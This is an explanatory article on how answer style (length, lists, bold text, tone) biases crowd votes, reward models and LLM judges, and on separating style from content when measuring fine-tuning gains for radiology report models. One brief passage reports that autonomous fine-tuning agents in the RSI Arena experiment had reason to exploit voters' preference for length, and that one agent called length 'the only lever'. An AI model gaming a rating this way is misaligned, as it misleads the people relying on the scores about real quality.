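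LMArena (now Arena) found support for the second explanation when it added the number of emojis and the answer's tone to the formula. A language model graded tone from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

Sometimes, though, tone is part of what the user asked for. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me". Adjusting for tone would remove the credit a model should get for following that request.

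*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the default view for Arena's model rankings since May 2025. Arena also publishes unadjusted rankings for text, images, search and documents. Each model has a rank based on its score and a range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow. Arena defines the best rank in that range as one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above the model's own. The listing rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, admit only models generally available to the public.

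### Crowds, experts and LLM judges

How much the adjustment matters seems to depend on who compares the answers. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They tested how well these models predicted three sets of preferences: crowd votes from Chatbot Arena, labels by GPT-4, and labels by trained annotators who followed detailed guidelines. They then added the same four style differences to the prediction.

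Style control changed the results considerably for the crowd votes and the GPT-4 labels, but hardly at all for the expert labels. With style controlled, the 72B model predicted crowd votes better than the 7B model did, an advantage that did not appear in the raw results.

Some improvement was inevitable, because the team fitted the style terms to the same labels they were predicting, and extra terms can't make the fit worse. The contrast between the three groups is more informative. Wang and colleagues suggest that careful quality control made the expert labels less sensitive to style. But the groups labelled different questions and answers, so the experts may have had pairs that differed less in style. Having experts label a sample of the Chatbot Arena pairs would settle this.

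The reward models first learned to favour longer answers. Early in training, the effect of length was largest on StackExchange, where the models chose correctly in 82% of pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% of pairs in which they had preferred the shorter one. With more training, accuracy rose on the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer and stayed about the same on the others. A short training run on preference data may therefore teach a model mostly to prefer long answers.

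The instructions given to an LLM judge matter too. Wang and colleagues had their reward models pick the best of 256 answers to each question and scored the picks on two tests. On AlpacaEval, the scores closely followed answer length unless the team applied length control. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is instructed to look for concise answers, the trends were much the same with and without style control. The two judges also differ in other ways, but asking for concision may have some of the same effect as a statistical adjustment.

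A judge's preferences can also be unrelated to the qualities that developers care about. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had crowd workers, experts and language models rate answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Since the researchers had planted the flaws, a hidden difference in quality is unlikely to explain these ratings.

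Later work complicates the idea that LLM judges are more easily swayed by length than people are. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared six LLM judges with human raters on the same answers. They modelled a judge's underlying score as

judge's score = β × human score + γ × features of the answer

so γ measures how far the judge departs from people. On 5,000 Chatbot Arena questions, γ for text length was negative for all six judges, from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for its smallest version. For bold text it was positive, from 0.25 to 0.77. Compared with people, the judges gave less credit for length and more for bold type. They may still have liked long answers, only less than people did.

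Maia Polo and colleagues suspect that the conflict with Dubois and colleagues' work comes from analysing individual answers rather than whole models. They found the same pattern for GPT-4 Turbo, the AlpacaEval judge. On technical questions, the differences between judges and people weren't statistically significant, but there were fewer of those questions. If the six judges are typical, removing the effect of length from a judge's scores could make them agree less with human votes. Whether that is a loss depends on what the scores are for. Wu and Aji's results suggest that human votes are a poor standard for factual accuracy.

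### Ten fine-tuned versions of one model

The RSI Arena experiment of October 2026 comes closest to applying style control to fine-tuning gains. Huang and colleagues gave ten AI agents the same pretrained model from NVIDIA and had each agent fine-tune its own copy without human help. Visitors to a website then compared the resulting assistants without knowing which was which. NVIDIA's own post-trained version, NVIDIA Instruct, served as a reference. In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its model and had three more days to improve it.

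Because all ten models were fine-tuned from the same model, the difference between two ratings is also the difference between two fine-tuning gains. Controlling for style reduced the gap between the best and worst models from 365 points to 208, so the measured differences in style accounted for about 43% of the original gap. NVIDIA Instruct led the best agent's model by 1,182 to 1,161 before the adjustment, but the two were nearly equal afterwards, at 1,094 and 1,095.

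The table compares the style coefficients with those from Chatbot Arena. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | First stage | Second stage | Chatbot Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) | 0.25 |
| Lists | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) | 0.03 |
| Headers | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) | 0.02 |
| Bold text | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) | 0.02 |

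Lists and bold text weighed more than length in the first stage, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could be due to chance. In the second stage, length weighed most and bold text had no effect. The estimates come from 795 and 1,096 votes, too few to separate features that tend to occur together.

Style control didn't bring the ratings closer to benchmark performance. Huang and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA Instruct each model closed on 12 benchmarks. In the first stage, this progress correlated with the human ratings at 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. If the adjustment had removed only irrelevant preferences, the correlation should have risen, though ten models are too few to detect a modest rise. In the second stage, the correlations were 0.19 without style control and 0.30 with it, neither distinguishable from zero.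 Style also affects benchmark scores. One model scored 2.3 on a set of science questions because it left the required answer line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers.

The correlation between a model's typical answer length and its rating also remained high after the adjustment, falling only from 0.78 to 0.72. One reason may be that the shortest answers really were worse. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came last in the first stage, with a median answer of 61 tokens. In the second stage its median was 508 tokens, and its style-controlled gap to NVIDIA Instruct shrank from 207 points to 35, while its benchmark progress rose by only 4 percentage points.

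Those longer answers may have been more complete, in which case the voters were right to prefer them, or the formula may have removed too little of the advantage of length. The agents had reason to exploit any such advantage, and one concluded from its votes that length was "the only lever". But length doesn't explain every improvement, since the model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points on NVIDIA Instruct while its answers stayed about the same length.

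### Removing too much or too little

A long answer may be padded or may contain more correct information, and its token count doesn't show which. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues divide what an LLM judge rewards into two parts. Desirability covers qualities that are independent of length, such as correctness. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which depends on length. In their experiments, length influenced the judge through information mass. An adjustment that removes the whole effect of length therefore also removes credit for giving the user more information.

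To see how this happens, let c be the amount by which A's answer exceeds B's in correct content, and δ the weight that voters give it. Suppose that c rises with the difference in length, so that on average c = κz. If the formula has a term for length but none for content, the estimated length coefficient is roughly

estimated γ = true γ + δκ

In the invented example, the estimate of γ was 0.41. If half of that came from extra correct content, only about 0.2 should count as style. Fitting the same votes with γ fixed at 0.2 gives A a lead of 57 points, compared with 36 after the full adjustment and 78 before it. Someone would have to check the answers to find out which figure is right, because the votes don't show it.

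LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining each step makes an answer both longer and better.

The adjustment can also fail to remove some effects of style. The four terms wouldn't capture the authoritative tone that Gudibande and colleagues' models copied from ChatGPT, or a habit of praising the user's question. If these habits win votes, they raise β and are counted as quality. Both errors can affect the same comparison, so an adjusted lead may overstate or understate the difference in content.

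The formula also assumes that each feature has the same effect on every question and every voter. If half the voters like long answers and half like short ones, the length coefficient can be near zero, and the adjustment would change almost nothing even if length had decided every vote. A positive coefficient also implies that a longer answer is always better, which may be a fair approximation for chat. In RSI Arena's first stage, the longer answer won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Researchers can test these assumptions by fitting separate coefficients for different kinds of question, or by replacing length with a curve that peaks at a preferred length.

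The double rewriting that Reber and colleagues used with reward models avoids some of these problems. Both versions come from the same original, whereas the regression compares answers by different models that may differ in knowledge as well as length. Rewriting is also practical with a reward model because it can score any number of new texts, while human voters would have to compare every new pair. But when the rewriting changes length, a much shorter version may have to leave out facts.

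Researchers could combine the two methods. They would first shorten a few hundred answers, check that no claims had changed, and have people vote on the original and shortened versions. These votes would give an estimate of γ that reflects padding alone. Researchers could then fix γ at that value when analysing the full set of votes, so that credit for extra content stays in β. In 2024, LMSYS proposed randomized trials of length and formatting for much the same reason.

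### Votes on medical reports

Using the regression for radiology would first require readers who can see the image, because voters who have only the two texts can't tell when one report omits an effusion.

The style terms would also have to change, because radiology reports seldom use bold type and vary more in abbreviations, sentence fragments, stock phrases and the order of findings. Words per finding would be a better measure than total length, which also rises when a report includes more findings. The number of normal findings listed needs its own term because it is a matter of reporting convention.

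Readers could also count each report's errors against the image, and the formula could include the difference:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + style terms + δ × difference in errors)

The error term would show how much of A's lead comes from more accurate reports, and the style terms would show how much comes from the measured features of its writing. β would then capture only the preference that neither explains, so it would no longer measure correctness. Radiologists and referring doctors would need separate style coefficients, since radiologists prefer short impressions and referring doctors may not.

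Fine-tuning may change report length so much that the untuned model's reports are all long and the tuned model's are all short. Developers then can't use the votes to separate the effect of length from that of the model. They could solve this by prompting both versions for short, medium and long reports, as Dubois and colleagues did with chat models.

The number of votes needed would be a serious obstacle. In RSI Arena's first stage, 795 votes narrowed the length coefficient only to between −0.04 and 0.37. Halving that range would take about four times as many votes, or roughly 3,200. If a radiologist needed two minutes to look at an X-ray and compare two reports, 3,200 votes would take more than 100 hours.

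However well the formula adjusted for style, a rating based on votes would give every case the same weight. A model that overlooked a dangerous pneumothorax in one X-ray out of 100, but wrote the better report for the other 99, could win 99% of the votes. A hospital would need a count of serious errors alongside the rating.

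## Measuring a gain with style held fixed

A developer who still has the starting model can measure the role of style without collecting votes. A language model rewrites the reports of both the starting and the fine-tuned model in one style, and the developer scores them before and after rewriting. No published study of radiology reports seems to give a fine-tuning gain both with and without such rewriting, so the numbers in the worked example below are invented. Banerjee and colleagues scored simulated reports. Jeong and colleagues rewrote the references for nine models but didn't compare any of them with its own starting point. For chat assistants, the RSI Arena team published rating gaps with and without a regression adjustment for style.

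### Four scores instead of two

The evaluator needs X-rays from patients who appear in neither model's training data, each with a reference report from the target hospital. The procedure has three steps:

1. Have both models report on every X-ray, and score the reports as written.
2. Have one language model, the rewriter, put all the reports into the hospital's style. Give it a short style guide and some of the hospital's reports on other patients, but not the image, the reference for the case or the name of the model that wrote the report.
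3. Score the rewritten reports with the same metric against the same references.

| Invented scores | As written | Rewritten in the reference style | Effect of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.22 | 0.28 | +0.06 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.30 | 0.31 | +0.01 |
| Gain from fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

The total gain is 0.08. When both sets of reports are in the hospital's style, the gain is 0.03, so the other 0.05 is associated with style. Rewriting raises the starting model's score much more because the fine-tuned model already writes much like the hospital. If rewriting had raised the fine-tuned model's score from 0.30 to 0.36, the evaluator would have had reason to suspect that the rewriter was changing more than style.

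The rewriter doesn't see the image, so it can add a missed effusion only by guessing, unlike a model that reads the image with example reports in its prompt. But the 0.03 can still partly reflect reporting convention. If only the fine-tuned model mentions the normal findings that the hospital's radiologists usually list, rewriting doesn't remove that difference.

Both sets of reports must go through the same rewriter, because using a different one for each set could produce part of the measured gain. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compared 300 original texts with rewrites by three language models on 13 markers of style. Even when the prompt asked only for a rewrite, the average change was large (a Cohen's d of 1.16, where 0.8 usually counts as large), and its size differed substantially between the models. Telling the models to keep the author's voice reduced the changes only partly, so the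 rewrites still need to be checked even when the instructions are careful.

### Which style to hold fixed

The evaluator could also hold style fixed by rewriting the fine-tuned model's reports in the starting model's style. Suppose the rewritten reports score 0.23, compared with 0.22 for the starting model's reports. The gain with style held fixed is then 0.23 − 0.22 = 0.01, and the remaining 0.07 of the total gain is associated with the change in style.

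Both results can be right, because with a style-sensitive metric the same improvement in content may be worth 0.03 in the hospital's wording and only 0.01 in the starting model's. The remaining 0.02 arises only when better content and matching style occur together, and neither can claim it alone. Averaging over both orders of change divides it equally:

| Order of change | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
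| Style first, then content | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Content first, then style | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.02 | 0.06 |

In the first row, changing the style raises the score from 0.22 to 0.28, and then changing the content raises it to 0.31. Replacing the rewriter's wording with the fine-tuned model's own lowers it to 0.30, so style contributes 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. Game theorists use the same kind of averaging over orders, called the Shapley value, to divide a joint profit among partners. An evaluator who separated wording, reporting convention and content would have six orders to average.

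For a related reason, Jeong and colleagues applied two style changes to each reference in both orders and averaged the scores. The changes imitated a terse radiologist, who leaves out normal findings and describes organs as a whole, and the rewritten text depended on which change came first. A further change could partly undo the earlier ones. Turning "pleura appear normal" into "no pneumothorax, no pleural effusion" made the terse references longer again, and the share of model pairs that swapped ranks on CRIMSON fell from 6.2% to 4.9%.

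The average is a fair way to divide the gain, but it doesn't describe reports that anyone will read. A hospital that plans to use the model should give more weight to the 0.03, because its doctors will read reports in the hospital's style. Jeong and colleagues similarly recommend references that follow local conventions when a hospital is considering a model, and references in several reporting styles for broader comparisons.

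Of the two scores, 0.22 and 0.23, only the second comes from text that has been through the rewriter. Reber and colleagues' double rewrite would remove this difference. The evaluator would rewrite the starting model's reports into the hospital's style and then back into their original style, and use the score of the result in place of the 0.22.

### Uncertainty in the split

A gain of 0.03 could be due to the choice of patients. The evaluator can check this with a paired bootstrap. A program draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set. It keeps all of each patient's X-rays and scores together, then recalculates the content and style parts. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each part. Xu and colleagues include bootstrap and permutation tests in their software package.

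Whole patients are drawn because X-rays of the same person tend to be alike. MIMIC-CXR has 227,835 reports from 64,588 patients, about 3.5 each, and treating every report as independent would usually make the intervals too narrow. Both models' scores for each case are kept together so that much of the variation they share, such as the lower scores on a hard case, cancels out in the difference.

Suppose the difference between the two models' rewritten reports has a standard deviation of 0.15 across patients. With 100 patients, the interval around 0.03 would run from just above zero to 0.06. With 500, it would run from about 0.017 to 0.043.

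Reporting the two parts in points is safer than reporting them as shares of the gain. Style accounts for 63% of the gain in the example, but if the total gain were close to zero, a tiny change in one score could move that share by hundreds of percentage points. The bootstrap does not capture variation in the rewriting, so the evaluator should run the rewriter several times, although repeated runs will not reveal a mistake that the rewriter makes every time.

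### Checks on the rewriting

The rewriter has to preserve the models' errors. If it corrects some of them, it will help the model that makes more. For example, if the starting model makes 2.0 errors per report and the fine-tuned model 1.5, a rewriter that removes a fifth of all errors will shrink the difference from 0.5 to 0.4.

The evaluator can test for this by inserting known errors, such as a wrong side, a reversed negation or a missing finding, and counting how many remain after rewriting. To prepare test reports for RadSEM, Yang and colleagues altered some of the metric's single-finding sentences, then had GPT-5 combine them into ordinary prose and told it to preserve the altered content. A test of a rewriter would also need someone to check the finished text for each error.

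To standardize reference reports in *S-RRG-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 reword the locations of findings and told it to make sure each location was "plausible for the given disease". If an evaluator used this prompt on a model's reports, GPT-4 could correct mistakes that the test should count.

A rewriter may also add findings. If the hospital's reports usually contain "no pneumothorax", a rewriter that imitates them may insert the phrase into a report that never mentioned pneumothorax. Jeong and colleagues used a separate call to o3 to check whether the original contained the information that each change required. For the vast majority of reports, this check ruled out adding measurements because the original had none.

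Some reports will therefore have no acceptable rewrite. For instance, merging separate parts of the anatomy was possible for only about 29% of the ReXGradient studies. When Jeong and colleagues compared pairs of models, they kept the original score for reports without an acceptable rewrite, which makes style look less important than it is. An evaluator could instead calculate the split only for X-rays where both models' reports passed the check, and state how many X-rays that leaves.

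Radiologists should also compare a sample of rewrites with the originals, without knowing which model each pair came from. If they see no added or lost findings in 300 reports, the true rate of these errors could still be about 1%. The error rate for each model matters more than the overall rate, because errors that affect both models equally will partly cancel out when the models are compared.

A second radiologist's report on the same image shows what score a correct report gets in another style. Suppose radiologists from another hospital report on the test images, and their reports score 0.27 as written and 0.36 after rewriting. The fine-tuned model's reports score 0.30 as written, which would be higher than the radiologists' score and a clear warning about the metric. After rewriting, the model's reports score 0.31, which would be lower than the radiologists' score.

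The second reports won't all be correct, and they will lose some points because radiologists disagree about the image. Tanno and colleagues had other radiologists check the original reports. This identifies disputed statements but doesn't show how a newly written report would score. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, radiologists agreed only moderately on how serious the errors in a report were, so the three most senior reviewed every case that anyone had marked as critical and decided by majority. A panel like this could identify the second reports that are good enough to use.

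### One structured format for both texts

The evaluator can convert both the references and the models' reports into a common format instead of imitating one hospital's style. Delbrouck and colleagues had GPT-4 apply one such format to the Boston and Stanford reports, in an approach they call structured radiology report generation. The findings go under eight fixed headings, such as "Pleura" and "Cardiovascular", and the impression becomes a numbered list with the most important point first.

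The four models that the team fine-tuned in this format scored between 17.5 and 23.2 out of 100 on ROUGE-L for the findings section, and between 37.9 and 43.7 on F1 for the 55 disease labels. The team tested no untuned model, so it is unknown whether fine-tuned models still outperform untuned ones in this format.

A shared format doesn't remove every difference in presentation. For one model, RadGraph F1 on the impression was 22.1 when the metric compared the whole lists, but 10.2 when it compared them point by point, in order. Some of that drop reflects a difference in content, because the order of the points shows what the writer thought most urgent.

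Conversion can also change the content. Five radiologists reviewed a sample of GPT-4's versions and edited 70% of the findings sections and 56% of the impressions. Most edits were small, but one radiologist replaced a four-point impression with a single sentence about the right lung, omitting any mention of an enlarged heart and a dialysis catheter.

The format deliberately leaves out comparisons with earlier X-rays, so it can't show whether a model recognises that an effusion has grown. The removal was also incomplete, since one of the published conversions still mentions an "interval increase" in the lung opacities. According to *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), models trained on these reports still invent such comparisons. An evaluator could score such statements separately with Temporal Entity F1, a metric for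 changes over time in Xu and colleagues' package.

Kang and colleagues come closer to measuring a gain with format held fixed. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three models, including MedGemma 4B, on the same structured reports. One version received a single image. The other could also receive additional views, the reason for the examination and up to two earlier studies with their reports, although one model got only the reason for the examination when writing impressions. The extra information raised disease F1 by 2.3 to 4.2 points on the findings and by 1.3 to 7.1 points on the impression. Both versions were trained on the same format, so layout is unlikely to explain the gain. But an earlier report shows the model which lasting conditions the patient has and how the department describes them, so the gain doesn't prove that the model reads images better.

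A fixed format creates a new advantage for fine-tuning if the models must produce it themselves. Moll, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Structuring Radiology Reports*, gave language models ordinary reports to convert into Delbrouck and colleagues' format. The models received no images, only text that already contained the findings. Averaged over five models, fine-tuning still beat plain instructions by 263% on GREEN for the findings section, compared with 8.7% for the impression.

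The scoring probably explains much of this contrast. It compares findings under each heading separately and penalises departures from the template, so a correct finding under the wrong heading can lose its credit. If models had to write in this format directly from X-rays, the same advantage could be mistaken for better image reading. It would be fairer to let both models write freely and have a separate program convert their reports. Moll and colleagues' best small converter had fewer than 300 million parameters and outperformed every larger model that relied on prompts alone. A hospital could run such a program on its own computers, without sending patients' reports elsewhere.

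*S-RRG-Bench* standardizes the sentences too. A program extracts the diseases in each report, along with their certainty, severity and location, and inserts them into templates such as "no evidence of" followed by the disease. Li and colleagues argue that BLEU is suitable here because only the clinical details can vary. Their comparison of two trained models suggests that BLEU can still exaggerate a difference:

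| Model | BLEU-4 | Disease score | Detail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder trained from scratch | 0.268 | 0.444 | 0.344 |
| LLaMA3 3B | 0.399 | 0.459 | 0.377 |
| Increase | 49% | 3% | 10% |

The disease score measures how well the model identifies present and absent diseases, and the detail score covers certainty, severity and location. Sentence order affects BLEU but not the other two scores, so it may explain part of the larger rise in BLEU. The scores come from two different models, not one model before and after fine-tuning.

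The templates also discard a lot of information. The program recognises only 30 diseases, and it turns words such as "may" and "possible" into a certainty score from 1 to 3, even though some radiologists use these words out of habit.

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *X-ray Made Simple*, replaced each sentence in both reports with the closest match from a collection of about 50,000 sentences in everyday language. For pairs of sentences that looked alike but differed in meaning, this lowered the BLEU-1 score from 0.644 to 0.312, so shared stock phrases hid less of the difference.

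However, everyday language can lose details. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, scarring or slight collapse in the "left mid lung" becomes "minor scarring or collapse in the left lung". The matching step is also risky. They removed sentences that were very similar to others to keep the collection small. Two sentences that differ only in "left" and "right" might count as duplicates, and the replacement could then move an effusion to the wrong side.

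### Labels made from the image

Rewriting and conversion keep the reference report as the standard, including its mistakes and omissions. To avoid this, radiologists can label the findings on each image without seeing any report. A program such as CheXbert then extracts the findings from the models' reports, and the evaluator compares those findings with the radiologists' labels.

The choice of labels can turn a gain into a loss. In another invented example, a panel finds effusions on 100 X-rays. The hospital's reports mention 80 of these effusions, because its radiologists don't usually report tiny ones. Neither model reports an effusion where the panel sees none.

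| | Starting model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions, of the 80 effusions in the hospital's reports | 70 | 72 |
| Mentions, of the 20 tiny effusions left out | 15 | 3 |
| F1 against labels from the reports | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| F1 against labels from the images | 0.92 | 0.86 |

Fine-tuning taught the model to leave out tiny effusions, as the hospital's radiologists do. This raises its score when the labels come from the reports and lowers it when they come from the images. Whether the model got worse depends on whether those effusions matter to the patients, so the panel should record the size of each effusion as well as its presence.

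Style can still affect the result, because a program has to extract the findings from the models' reports. Delbrouck and colleagues checked two such programs against labels that radiologists had reviewed, after matching both to CheXbert's 14 categories. SRR-BERT's F1 was 0.84 on short structured sentences but only 0.58 on full reports, while CheXbert's was 0.65 and 0.62. If SRR-BERT is used, a model could appear to detect more disease just by switching to short, separate statements. Extracting findings from both the original and the rewritten reports would help reveal this. If the labels change, either the program has mislabeled one version or the rewriter has altered the content.

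Good image labels are expensive, and radiologists may disagree about some findings. The readings in *CheXthought* could supply these labels, except for findings such as pneumonia, on which the readers agreed poorly. For such findings, a follow-up CT scan or laboratory test would be a better standard where one exists. The panel also needs the patient's history, as the readers in a blinded study do.

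Google could apply this method to MedGemma without rewriting anything. It would run CheXbert on the two sets of reports that scored 21.9 and 30.3 on RadGraph F1, and compare the findings from each with a panel's labels for the same X-rays.
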